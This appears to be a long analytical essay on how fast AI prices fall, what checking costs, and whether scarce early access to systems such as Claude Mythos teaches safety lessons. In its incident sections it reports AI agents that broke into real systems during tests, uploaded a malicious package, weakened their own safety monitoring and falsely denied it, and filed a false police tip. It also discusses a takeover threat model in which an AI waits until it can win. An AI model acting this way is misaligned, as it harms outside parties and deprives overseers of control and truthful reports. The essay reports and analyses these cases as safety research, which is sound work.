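Token prices leave out the cost of finding out whether the AI succeeded. If a person checks every attempt, and the AI tries again after each failure, the full cost ratio is

cost ratio = (cost of one attempt + cost of one check) ÷ success rate

with both costs expressed as a share of what a person would charge for the task. The success rate depends heavily on the length of the task. *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* summarises a simple model of Ord's in which an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of human work. The success rate is then 50 per cent at the time horizon, 25 per cent at twice that length, and so on. The table uses this model and assumes that each attempt costs 3 per cent of the human price.

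| Task length, as a multiple of the time horizon | Success rate | Cost ratio if checking is free | If a check costs 10% of the human price | If a check costs 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One third | 79% | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.35 |
| 1 | 50% | 0.06 | 0.26 | 0.56 |
| 2 | 25% | 0.12 | 0.52 | 1.12 |
| 3 | 12.5% | 0.24 | 1.04 | 2.24 |
| 5 | 3% | 0.96 | 4.16 | 8.96 |

If checking the AI's work is free, AI stays cheaper than a person even on tasks nearly five times as long as its horizon. If each check costs a quarter of what a person would cost to do the task, AI becomes more expensive before tasks reach twice its horizon.

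These figures are rough. If the risk of failure drops as a task goes on, long tasks succeed more often than the table assumes. But some tasks are beyond a model, however many times it tries. People also miss errors, and a mistake that reaches a customer may cost more than the task was worth.

Cheaper tokens barely reduce the cost of checking, because most of it is human wages. At the time horizon, with checks at a quarter of the human price, the cost ratio is 0.56, and it would still be 0.50 if the AI were free. Checking could therefore slow the spread of AI long after the expensive period, as measured by the price of AI alone, has ended. This delay would last only until models become more reliable or a computer can do the checking, as it often can in mathematics and programming.

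AI is also most likely to cost more than human labour where that labour is cheap. A grid puzzle cost $26 with o3, five times the human price, but $26 buys only 13 minutes of an engineer's time. High prices therefore protect less against the research feedback loop, because AI researchers are among the world's most expensive workers. A company that pays a researcher $500 an hour would save money at launch by using an AI that could do the same work for $200 an hour, but an employer paying $20 an hour for office work would have to wait for the AI's price to fall tenfold.

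## How fast the price of a given capability falls

In the autumn of 2026, researchers published two estimates of how fast the price of a given AI capability falls, one of 13-fold a year and the other of 1.7-fold. An employer who needs AI to become ten times cheaper would wait about eleven months at the first rate and more than four years at the second. The estimates cover overlapping periods, and they differ mainly because the researchers priced different things and because prices fall for several reasons at once.

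### Why an existing capability gets cheaper

A model costs less to run if each token needs less computation. One way to achieve this is to distill a large model into a small one. Another is mixture of experts, which divides a model into parts and runs only a few for each token. DeepSeek-V3 uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token, which cuts the computation per token 18-fold, according to *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026). Better serving software, which runs the finished model on the chips, also lowers the cost. In speculative decoding, for example, a small model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them together, which takes less time than generating them one by one.

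Models can also learn to reason more briefly, so the price of a capability can fall even when the price per token rises. Epoch AI gives an example from FrontierMath, its set of hard mathematics problems. In April 2025 OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to score roughly 27 per cent. In December GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million to reach the same score. Each of GPT-5.2's tokens cost about three times as much, so the total cost fell only threefold in eight months, or about fivefold a year.

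The remaining causes are cheaper chips and lower profit margins. In early 2025, DeepSeek offered its R1 reasoning model at $0.55 per million input tokens, while OpenAI charged $15 for o1. Du attributes the high price of reasoning models to market power, arguing that nobody could profitably charge $0.55 if reasoning were inherently expensive. This argument holds only if DeepSeek was making a profit at that price.

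These causes are hard to separate in a more recent price cut. On 30 July 2026 OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna, its cheapest model, by 80 per cent, to $1.20 per million output tokens. Willison noted that this undercut Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, at $1.50, and Anthropic's cheapest current model, at $5. OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (2026) credits years of engineering, including recent work by GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in the family. Sol rewrote some of the software that runs it, which helped cut serving costs by 20 per cent, and its experiments made token generation over 15 per cent more efficient.

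If those two savings add together, they lower costs by about 30 per cent. That is far short of the 80 per cent price cut, so most of it must have come from older savings that OpenAI had not yet passed on, or from lower profits. Still, Sol's work is a small example of the research feedback loop lowering prices.

### The cheapest way to reach a given score

The best-known figure comes from OpenAI's Sam Altman, who wrote in *Three Observations* (2025) that the cost of using a given level of AI falls about tenfold every 12 months. He cited as evidence a 150-fold fall in the price per token between GPT-4 in early 2023 and GPT-4o in mid-2024.

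The example of a 150-fold price fall from GPT-4 to GPT-4o doesn't match the published prices. According to Epoch AI, GPT-4 cost $37.50 per million tokens in March 2023 and GPT-4o cost $7.50 in May 2024, a fivefold fall. The 150-fold figure fits GPT-4o mini, a smaller model that OpenAI released in July 2024 at $0.26. Using that model instead is partly defensible, because it scored higher than GPT-4 Turbo on a mathematics test. But the price fell about fourfold a year in the first comparison and more than fortyfold a year in the second, so neither gives a tenfold annual rate.

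In 2025, Epoch AI took the scores of well-known models on six benchmarks and tracked the price per token of the cheapest model that could match each score. The price fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the benchmark and the score. The price of matching GPT-4's score on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level science, fell 40-fold a year. The fastest falls were the most recent, and Epoch was less sure that they would last.

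A price per token leaves out how many tokens a model uses. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026) corrected for this in *The Price of Progress* by multiplying each model's token prices by the tokens it used to complete a benchmark. Their price data run from April 2024 to November 2025. They kept only models that no earlier model had beaten on both score and cost, then estimated how fast the cost fell for a fixed score.

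The cost of reaching a given score on GPQA Diamond fell by a factor of 5.3 a year (90 per cent confidence interval 2.4 to 11.5), and for competition mathematics it fell by a factor of 11.7 a year (5.3 to 25.9). For SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repair, the estimate was a factor of 4.7, but it was based on only 13 data points and the interval ran from 0.7 to 32, so the cost may not have fallen at all.

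Gundlach and colleagues also separated the causes of the fall. Anyone can run an open-weight model, so sellers can't add much profit to its price. The researchers therefore attributed the slower fall among open-weight models to technical progress and the rest to competition. They then divided out the improvement in chips, which they estimated cuts the cost of the same computing by 30 per cent a year. The annual factors below multiply to give the total, apart from rounding.

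| Cause | GPQA Diamond | Competition mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Better algorithms | 3.2 | 3.3 |
| Cheaper chips | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Competition | 1.2 | 2.5 |
| All causes | 5.3 | 11.7 |

"Algorithms" here covers everything left over, including distillation, better training data and mixture of experts. The technical part is nearly the same on both tests, and competition accounts for almost all of the difference between their rates. Profits can't keep shrinking indefinitely, so the slower rate is probably the better guide to the long run.

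*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026), a summary of a longer Epoch AI report, gives the highest of the recent estimates. Roodman and Bye calculated the lowest cost of reaching given scores on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill such as chess. That cost fell by an average of 47 per cent a quarter, or 13-fold a year. It fell 16- to 19-fold a year in mathematics and 7- to 10-fold in games.

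One of their examples is the price of scoring 75 per cent on GPQA Diamond. In January 2025 an OpenAI reasoning model could do this for $0.30 a question. (They call the model o3, but the one OpenAI released on the date they give was the smaller o3-mini.) Just under 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna reached the same score for $0.0004 a question, which they calculate as a 725-fold fall in price.

That is more than 80-fold a year, far above their own average, because the price of a new level of performance falls fastest at the beginning. It drops 66 per cent a quarter at first (75-fold a year) and 32 per cent a quarter two years later (4.7-fold a year). Roodman and Bye suggest that the first company to reach a level can briefly charge extra for it, until competitors arrive.

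### Price indices for the whole market

Economists usually want to know how prices changed in general, rather than how the lowest price changed. For products that improve quickly, such as computers, they often use a hedonic index. They estimate statistically how price depends on quality, then calculate how the price of a product of fixed quality would have changed.

In *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026) built a price index from weekly sales on OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can easily switch between models. The index adjusts for a model's capability, its speed, how much text it can handle, whether it reasons at length and whether its weights are open. Between February 2024 and October 2026, the index fell 71 per cent, or 3.4-fold, a year.

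The average price that buyers paid per token fell only 17 per cent a year. Buyers took most of the improvement as more capable models instead of lower bills. Companies hardly changed the prices of models already on sale. An index that follows the same models from week to week fell 14 per cent a year. Weighted by use, it rose about 11 per cent, because two popular models became more expensive after their launch offers ended.

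Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, found a much slower fall. Zhu collected 21,024 posted prices, mostly from archived web pages, and combined 4,605 benchmark scores into a single scale of capability. From January 2025 to July 2026, the price per token at a fixed capability fell by 40 per cent a year, or 1.7-fold (0.51 in natural logarithms). Other reasonable ways of handling errors in the capability scale gave falls of 29 to 59 per cent a year (0.34 to 0.89). An earlier version of the paper reported 52 per cent (0.73), but it included August 2026, when the prices came from a different source.

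The earlier version also gave a result for the price per completed task, but Zhu has withdrawn it. Zhu had only one set of token counts, measured in the summer of 2026, and had to apply it to every earlier month. The data can't show whether the price per task rose or fell.

Du looked at list prices without adjusting for quality. Prices in the cheapest group of models halved every 1.1 years and those in the middle group every 1.55 years, while flagship prices showed no clear trend. However, Du counts a model as a flagship only if it costs more than $5 per million input tokens, so a flagship whose price falls to $2 leaves the group and its price cut doesn't appear in the trend.

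To compare all these figures, one can convert them to the factor by which the price falls in a year:

annual factor = 1 ÷ (1 − fraction lost per quarter)⁴ = e^(annual fall in natural logarithms)

| Estimate | What it prices | Annual factor | Annual fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2025 | Cheapest model for a score, per token | 9 to 900 | 89 to 99.9% |
| Roodman and Bye, new level | Cheapest way to reach a score, per question | 75 | 99% |
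| Roodman and Bye, average | The same | 13 | 92% |
| *Three Observations* | "A given level of AI" | 10 | 90% |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Best-value models, per benchmark run | 5 to 10 | 80 to 90% |
| Roodman and Bye, after two years | Cheapest way to reach a score, per question | 4.7 | 79% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Models on one marketplace, per token, weighted by use | 3.4 | 71% |
| Du, cheapest group | List price per token, any quality | 1.9 | 47% |
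| Zhu | All listed models, per token, unweighted | 1.7 | 40% |

### Why the estimates disagree

The higher estimates measure the price for a buyer who always switches to the best-value model, while the hedonic indices average over many models, including poor-value ones that few people use. Zhu had usage data for 56 models in 2025, and their quality-adjusted price fell about 7-fold a year unweighted and 21-fold weighted by use. The sample is small and comes from a single marketplace, but it shows that the choice of models and weights could explain the whole gap between the estimates of 1.7 and 13.

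How fast the price falls also depends on how advanced the capability is. When Gundlach and colleagues grouped models by their GPQA Diamond scores, the price fell 31-fold a year in the highest group and only 1.7-fold in the lowest. In Zhu's data, the price of the cheapest models above the median capability of January 2025 fell only about 1.6-fold a year. Cheap models could already reach that level, so the steepest part of the fall was over.

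A study that ends a month earlier or later can also reach a noticeably different rate, because prices fall unevenly. Half of the fall in Zhu's index came in February and September 2025, because popular cheap models such as DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 nano entered the data then. The index did not fall at all from January to July 2026, and OpenAI's 80 per cent cut to Luna came on the second-last day of that period.

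Benchmark contamination probably makes the fall look faster than it is. If test questions leak into the training data, a new model that is small and cheap can seem to match a better one by reproducing memorized answers. Zhu checked whether benchmarks behaved differently for models released in different years, and found signs of this in six of the nine that could be checked. Leaving out those six hardly changed the ranking of the models, but it roughly halved the estimated extra cost of a more capable model. Under one method, it also reduced the estimated annual price fall from 2.4-fold to 1.5-fold. Models from different years differ in other ways, so leaked questions may not be the only reason the benchmarks behaved differently.

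The price of reaching a benchmark score also leaves out the cost of human checking. A commenter on Roodman and Bye's article therefore expected the price of finished work to fall much more slowly, and OpenAI advises business customers to count the cost of review and rework as well as tokens. Nobody has yet measured how fast the total cost of finished work falls.

### What the choice of rate does to the expensive period

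The formula for the expensive period gives very different answers at these rates. The table shows the number of years until a capability becomes affordable, for several ratios of launch cost to affordable price. In the second column of results, the fall in price slows steadily from 75-fold to 4.7-fold a year over the first two years, as Roodman and Bye observed, and is then assumed to stay at 4.7-fold.

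| Launch cost ÷ affordable price | 13-fold a year | 75-fold, slowing to 4.7-fold | 3.4-fold | 1.7-fold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.9 | 4.5 |
| 100 | 1.8 | 1.4 | 3.7 | 9.0 |
| 1,000 | 2.7 | 2.7 | 5.6 | 13.5 |
| 10,000 | 3.6 | 4.2 | 7.4 | 18.1 |

A capability that costs 100 times too much at launch stays too expensive for one and a half to nine years. That period could be barely long enough for a government to pass a law, or long enough to include several elections.

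The shorter estimates are more relevant to how soon a capability can spread, because someone who wants a job done needs only one cheap model that can do it. For the same reason, how fast prices fall for new levels of performance matters more than how fast they fall for old ones. But if contamination and brittleness inflate the benchmark scores of cheap models, the price of demanding work falls more slowly than the benchmarks imply. Two to four years seems a reasonable guess for a 100-fold fall in price.

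Compared with a steady 13-fold rate, a price fall that slows over time shortens the expensive period for capabilities that start moderately expensive and lengthens it for those that start extremely expensive. A system that initially costs 10,000 times too much loses most of that excess in its first two years, but the rest falls at the slower rate.

Launch costs can also rise from one generation to the next. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the best available model on their benchmarks rose 3- to 18-fold a year, even as the cost of reaching any given score fell. If prices fall tenfold a year after launch and each year's best model costs three times as much at launch as the last, its abilities take about six months longer to become affordable than the last model's did. If it costs 18 times as much, they take 15 months longer. In both cases, affordable AI falls further behind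 the best AI every year. This has mattered little so far, because a benchmark question that costs 30 cents is still far cheaper than an expert, and the cost of software tasks has not risen relative to engineers' pay.

### Computing, DNA sequencing and batteries

Roodman and Bye found that the price of AI had fallen four times faster than that of DNA sequencing, six times faster than that of computing and 18 times faster than that of lithium batteries. These appear to be ratios of logarithmic rates, so a percentage drop in price that takes one year for AI would take four years for DNA sequencing. The annual factors given below for the other technologies are calculated from these ratios.

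| Technology | Annual factor | Years for a 100-fold fall |
|---|---|---|
| AI at a fixed benchmark score | 13 | 1.8 |
| DNA sequencing | 1.9 | 7 |
| Computing | 1.5 | 11 |
| Lithium batteries | 1.15 | 32 |
| Electricity, in the century to 1973 | 1.05 | 97 |

The computing figure is close to the version of Moore's law that Altman used for comparison, a doubling every 18 months, or 1.6-fold a year. AI's lead depends heavily on the estimate used. At 4.7-fold a year, the rate for two-year-old levels of performance, AI's price still falls more than twice as fast as that of DNA sequencing. At Zhu's 1.7-fold, it has fallen only slightly faster than the price of computing, and more slowly than that of DNA sequencing. The comparison with batteries is also imperfect, because two models with the same exam score may differ greatly in what else they can do, while a kilowatt-hour of storage is the same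 thing every year.

All of these rates describe a fall over time. An experience curve instead relates cost to the total amount ever produced:

cost = cost of the first unit × (cumulative output)^(−b)

If b is 0.32, every doubling of cumulative output cuts the cost by 20 per cent. On this curve, a product gets 20 per cent cheaper each year if its cumulative output doubles once a year, and 67 per cent cheaper if it doubles five times.

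AI's output has grown about that fast. Zhang and colleagues report that OpenRouter handled 12 billion tokens a week in February 2024 and 164 trillion by October 2026, which is about five doublings a year. If the rest of the market grew similarly, the price fell about 21 per cent with each doubling of output at their rate of 71 per cent a year, or 39 per cent at the 13-fold rate. On this view, AI may be getting cheaper so quickly partly because people are using so much more of it.

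Whether research or production experience lowers the price affects the argument about time to prepare. If research lowers it, the price will fall just as fast even while almost nobody can afford the system. If production experience lowers it, a very expensive system will stay expensive for longer, because few people will use it and its makers will learn slowly. If the price falls 20 per cent with each doubling of output, a 100-fold fall takes about 21 doublings. That would take four years at OpenRouter's rate of growth, but 21 years if output doubles once a year.

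When output and price both change at steady rates, it is hard to tell statistically whether prices fall because of research or because companies gain experience serving models. The price of an individual model barely falls while a company serves it and gains experience with it, which suggests that research matters more. Most of the decline comes with new models. But companies apply what they learn from serving one model to the next, and sales fund the research, so a system that few people buy could still get cheaper more slowly.

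### What could slow the fall

Small models may eventually reach a limit. Epoch AI's concerns about a minimum useful size and about brittle distilled models apply most to long, varied work, which benchmarks measure worst. DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash, which did well on the old ARC puzzles but very badly on the new games, may be an example. If a cheap model does well on a benchmark but can't do the work the benchmark is meant to represent, the price of that work hasn't fallen. The slower price declines at older levels of performance might be an early sign of such a limit, but they could equally come from the end of launch premiums.

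Subsidies are a separate concern. *AI costs spike as subscriptions hit pricing wall* (Morales, 2026) reported that the use allowed by a $200 ChatGPT subscription could cost as much as $14,000 at OpenAI's per-token prices. Companies have begun to limit such discounts. In April 2026, Anthropic stopped letting subscribers run the agent tool OpenClaw on their plans and moved that use to pay-as-you-go billing (Tangermann, 2026, *The Horrible Economics of AI Are Starting to Come Crashing Down*).

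The 70-fold gap exaggerates the subsidy, because few subscribers use their whole allowance and the price per token may include a large profit. Ending the subsidy also wouldn't change the main estimates, which use prices per token rather than subscription fees. Another commenter on Roodman and Bye's article raised a more relevant possibility, that AI companies have also been selling tokens at a loss. Even then, ending the subsidy would raise prices only once. If prices doubled and then kept falling 13-fold a year, the expensive period would last about three months longer. If they fell 1.7-fold a year, it would last 16 months longer.

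A chip shortage could do more to slow the fall in the price of a given capability, because chip prices can keep rising. *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* (Phillips, 2026) reported that token prices fell in 2026 while the cost of renting AI chips rose. The cloud company Nebius raised its on-demand rental prices by about 30 per cent in June, and Amazon raised some of its own by about 20 per cent in July, according to the Chinese journalist 潘 in *AI算力成本节节攀升，GPU价格"像石油一样"随供需起伏*. Nebius then announced a second increase from 1 October, according to KSL's *Nebius hikes AI cloud prices again as demand for computing power soars*.

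Suppose better algorithms keep cutting the computing needed for a task 3.2-fold a year. If computing also gets 30 per cent cheaper each year, the price of the task falls 4.6-fold a year, and a capability that starts 100 times too expensive becomes affordable in three years. If the price of renting computing instead rises 20 per cent a year, the price of the task still falls 2.7-fold a year, but the same capability takes 4.7 years to become affordable.

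The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argues that computing could become more than ten times as expensive over the next few years, as the Chinese blogger 奋进的肚腩 (2026) recounts in *AI越来越便宜，认真回答却开始变贵*. Anthropic's revenue had grown tenfold in a year, while AI laboratories' computing power was growing only about threefold. Patel thinks three things explain the difference: companies are earning more from each chip, they are moving chips from training to serving customers, and chips are getting more expensive. Patel gave himself two hours to write his piece and presents its numbers as rough. If rents rose tenfold over four years, the same progress in algorithms would lower prices just 1.8-fold a year, close to Zhu's rate.

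Patel argues that if one chip could run an AI as good as a human software engineer all year, it should rent for about $250,000 a year, whatever it cost to make. While such chips are scarce, buyers would bid up the price of the AI's work towards the price of the human's, and better software would make each chip more valuable instead of making the work cheap. Prices would then stay high for longer for ordinary buyers, but this would not hold back companies that already own the chips.

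## What experience with early, expensive systems can teach about safety

A period when powerful AI is scarce makes the world safer only if someone uses that time to find the AI's faults. Developers mostly expect to do this by running a system, watching it fail and repairing it, as engineers usually do. If the first AI with a dangerous ability costs too much to spread, or its developer lets only a few people use it, many of its faults should appear while they can do little damage. The developer can then fix them before millions of people have access. This is why Ord wanted researchers to study expensive systems early.

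### OpenAI's case for learning by release

Sam Altman made a version of this argument in *Planning for AGI and beyond*, which OpenAI published in 2023. AGI might arrive soon or late, and the takeoff after it might be slow or fast. Altman wrote that many people at OpenAI considered soon and slow the safest of the four combinations. A slow takeoff leaves more time to solve safety problems by experiment. He thought an early start makes it easier for developers to coordinate. He also thought it makes a slow takeoff more likely, because it leaves less of a compute overhang, meaning computing power that developers could suddenly use once someone found the right method. If the total computing power of the world's AI chips kept growing at its recent rate, a method found three years later would have roughly 36 times as much computing power to run on.

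Altman's later attempts to raise money for chip factories are hard to reconcile with the argument about overhang, since more chips make the overhang larger. A short timeline also leaves fewer years for research that doesn't need a powerful model. Altman wrote that OpenAI's best safety work had come from working with its most capable models. If safety knowledge mostly comes from such work, waiting teaches little. But for a researcher who thinks the problem needs new theory first, a short timeline would take away most of the useful time.

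In 2019 OpenAI held back the full version of GPT-2, a weak model by today's standards, for about nine months. The company's 2025 statement, *How we think about safety and alignment*, explains that caution as practice for a single, sudden AGI moment. By 2025 OpenAI instead expected a series of increasingly useful systems, and concluded that it would learn from using each system how to make the next one safe. That conclusion depends on continuous takeoff, in which most of a new system's faults should be versions of faults people have already seen.

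How much people learn also depends on how much they use a system. If a fault appears in a fraction p of sessions, and the sessions are independent, then

chance of seeing the fault at least once in n sessions = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

For a fault that appears once in a million sessions, this gives:

| Sessions | Chance that the fault appears at least once |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1% |
| 100,000 | 10% |
| 1 million | 63% |
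| 10 million | more than 99.9% |

Fifty organisations running 200 sessions a day each would take 100 days to reach a million sessions. A public product with ten million sessions a day would produce a one-in-a-million fault about ten times a day. A scarce system is therefore a good way to find common faults, but rare ones will mostly turn up after it has spread. The formula also depends on somebody recognising the fault when it happens and on p staying the same as the AI becomes more capable, and neither is safe to assume.

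### Who could use Claude Mythos

Amodei said in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series* that Anthropic delayed the first version of Claude by roughly six months because it wasn't sure of the model's safety properties. The company's Mythos models are a much better test of the argument, because a limited group of outsiders used them for months before the public could.

Anthropic's staff had the first version from 24 February 2026, according to *Beware delaying public deployment*, an essay on one of the AI Futures Project's blogs. A data leak revealed the model to the public in March, and Anthropic announced it in April. Fortune's *Anthropic releases its first Mythos model to the public* (2026) reports that the company at first considered such models too dangerous to release because they were so good at finding weaknesses in software.

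| Date in 2026 | Model | Who could use it | Price per million output tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 February | First version of Mythos | Anthropic's staff | – |
| April | Mythos Preview | 11 launch partners and over 40 other organisations | $125 |
| 9 June | Fable 5 | General public | $50 |
| 9 June | Mythos 5 | Organisations that already had Mythos Preview | $50 |
| 12 June | Both | No customers | – |
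| 1 July | Fable 5 | General public | $50 |
| September | Fable 5.1 | General public | $50 |
| September | Mythos 5.1 | Vetted partners | $50 |
| Later | Mythos 5.2 | Vetted security and life-science users | $40 |

The April partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* describes the programme as a head start for defenders, who could use the model to find and fix weaknesses before attackers had anything similar. The model had already found thousands of previously unknown vulnerabilities in critical software.

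Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model. For general release, Anthropic mainly added classifiers, smaller AI systems that check for dangerous requests and stop the main model from answering them. If a request concerns cyberattacks, most of biology and chemistry, or an attempt to copy the model by distillation, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. This happened in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions. Anthropic also began keeping business customers' traffic for 30 days to spot attacks spread over many requests.

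In the month before launch, the company doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on cybersecurity safeguards. Outsiders tried to bypass the safeguards in a bug bounty lasting more than 1,000 hours. None found a universal jailbreak, a technique that unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviour, although the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short test.

Three days after the launch, the US government barred foreign nationals from using either model. It had learned that Amazon researchers could get Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality, so it cut off every customer. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI company Anthropic suspends access to Claude Fable 5*, called the ban the first known US use of export controls of its kind.

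Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) plays down the discovery, reporting that weaker models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities and that every model the company tested could write the same code. Anthropic nevertheless trained a new classifier that blocks the technique more than 99 per cent of the time but raises more false alarms during ordinary programming. The government lifted the order on 30 June.

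Anthropic has an interest in calling the fault minor, though it named the models that matched Fable 5, so others can check. Even by Anthropic's account in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), outside researchers found a gap that thousands of hours of testing had not closed. The episode also showed that companies and governments had no common way to judge how serious a jailbreak is. Anthropic and its partners have since begun drafting one, which scores a jailbreak on how much ability it unlocks, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort an attacker needs, and how easily others could find it.

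### What price did and what restriction did

Mythos Preview was expensive, but its price would not have stopped a determined attacker from using it. At $125 per million output tokens, $1,000 buys eight million tokens, and one successful extortion could repay that many times over. The high price also got in the way of learning, and Anthropic had to offset it for the people it wanted to use the model. It committed up to $100 million in credits, enough for 800 billion output tokens at the list price.

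The June launch separates the effects of price and restriction almost as well as an experiment would. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 launched on the same day at the same price, but only one was open to everyone. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* gives an output price of $40, less than Fable 5's at launch, but only vetted users can have the model. Anthropic, and for nineteen days the government, decided who could use it.

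Price and a chip shortage affected how much people used Fable 5. It cost twice as much as Anthropic's Opus models, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). Anthropic planned to include it in subscriptions for only two weeks, then charge for each use until the company had more capacity. These limits slowed the model's spread a little, but they had nothing to do with its safety.

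For learning about safety, restricting access to an AI system has some advantages over charging a high price for it. A developer can give access to people who repair software and refuse it to those who attack it, whereas anyone with enough money can pay a high price. The developer can also keep the restriction in place until the safeguards are ready. When Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported the September update, Fable's price had not changed, but Anthropic had adjusted the safeguards and Mythos was still restricted. However, a restriction works only while the developer maintains it and no rival sells something equivalent.

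### Accidents with real systems

The classifiers deal with people who misuse a model, but early use has also revealed faults in how the models behave. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. In one case Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic judged the behaviour misaligned because the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly, but it found no attempt at concealment in these cases. Meta and Google have confirmed that their models also entered real companies' systems during tests.

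By mid-October, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). A few days later, ABC News reported in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) that agents had twice taken routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One of them then falsely denied it. OpenAI said this might be harmless over-persistence, but that it had no satisfying explanation.

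In October, after finding that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, Anthropic took one quick, simple step and suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. This prevents the same kind of accident in those evaluations but doesn't remove the tendency that led to it. Anthropic's automated assessment at the June launch had rated Mythos 5's level of misaligned behaviour as low and similar to that of Opus 4.8. An average over many artificial situations is evidently a poor guide to what a model will do when a test accidentally involves real systems.

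People learned of some incidents only months later. In July Claude Haiku 4.5, a small, cheap model, submitted a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website, and the company took two months to detect and report it. An OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal in June, but the Australian government did not hear of it until September, as Information Age reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

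Anthropic released Fable 5.1 twelve weeks after Fable 5, and Fable 5.2 ten weeks after that. At that pace, a developer that takes two months to notice a fault has two to four weeks left to understand and repair it before the next release, and its staff may already be using the next model. If the research feedback loop shortens the intervals further, developers will notice each model's faults only after its successor is out, unless they also get faster at noticing them.

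### The first system that could win

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, think this kind of learning fails where people most need it. Their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) distinguishes the time before an AI could overpower humanity from the time after. Developers can learn only from the time before, when a badly behaved AI fails and they can correct it. The first AI that could overpower humanity has to behave well even though nobody has tested one in that position, and if it doesn't, nobody gets a second try. They compare the problem to a space probe, because engineers can test every part on the ground but can't bring the probe back after launch to repair what the tests missed.

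In the formula for rare faults, p might depend on whether the AI is able to seize control. Suppose an AI would try only if it expected to succeed. Then p is zero for every system too weak to succeed, but might be close to one for the first system strong enough. Even a billion harmless sessions with the weaker systems would be no evidence that p is low for the stronger one.

People who expect a continuous takeoff reply that AI will not go from helpless to unstoppable in a single step. They expect that an AI able to take over a company's servers for a day should come first, then one able to do it for a month, and only later one able to defeat every government. At each step, developers would have AIs nearly as capable as the new one to monitor it and defend against it. If AIs have a dangerous tendency, developers should therefore see clumsy attempts long before a competent one.

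Yudkowsky's answer is that a patient AI, as described earlier, would do nothing suspicious until it expected to get away with everything. The 2026 incidents are some evidence that current models don't behave this way, since in Anthropic's four cases the models blundered into real systems without trying to hide it. But these models were pursuing tasks people had given them, not plotting to take control. Their recklessness shows that clumsy misbehaviour comes early, as the continuous view predicts, but we can't infer from it whether a cleverer model would also be clumsy.

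To test whether safety lessons from weaker AIs carry over to stronger ones, a developer could publish a forecast before training each model, using only data from earlier models, of how often it will deceive its users or exceed its permissions. The accuracy of these forecasts would be more useful evidence than good behaviour alone, since both sides expect weak AIs to behave well most of the time. If the forecasts held over several generations, including ones with large gains in ability, that would suggest the lessons carry over. If each generation produced new kinds of fault, or an old repair stopped working whenever ability rose, Yudkowsky and Soares would look closer to the truth.

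Researchers could also test whether a model misbehaves more when it thinks it is more likely to succeed. They would put it in a convincing situation where it could gain money or computing power unnoticed, and vary the odds of success. Misbehaviour that rises sharply with the odds would be a sign of the patient AI. A flat result would be weaker evidence against it, because a capable model may recognise the test. The four incidents also show how fragile such tests are, although the models there made the opposite mistake to the one the tests rely on, treating real systems as simulated.

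Even Christiano does not now claim that lessons from current models will be enough. In Patel's interview *Paul Christiano* (2026), he expects two kinds of repair to help for the next few generations: fixing reward hacks, in which a model gets a high score in training without doing what its trainers wanted, and building better graders. But he thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence. He puts the chance of a superintelligence able to overthrow the government within a year at one in three if nobody slows down, so those few generations might not take long.

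Daniel Kokotajlo and the researcher Ege Erdil reached the same disagreement by a different route in Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026). They largely agreed on the need for a plan, but disagreed about how much evidence the mostly pleasant behaviour of today's AIs provides about future AIs that greatly outnumber and outthink people.

### The gap between internal and public models

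Even if experience with one system makes the next one safer, it matters who has that experience. *Model access for third parties* lists ways outsiders could lose access to the best models, and ranks companies never releasing them as the most serious, worse than releasing them late. Outside researchers then cannot study the newest models, and nobody can check what the developers say about them.

A takeoff can be continuous for a company's staff and sudden for everyone else. *Speculating on secret intelligence explosions* points out that if companies release models as often as before while capabilities grow faster, the public will see larger jumps. Anthropic used Mythos internally for 15 weeks before Fable's launch. The Epoch Capabilities Index previously rose 14 points a year, or about four points every 15 weeks. If progress has doubled in speed, as METR estimated for Anthropic, the index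 would rise about eight points in the same period.

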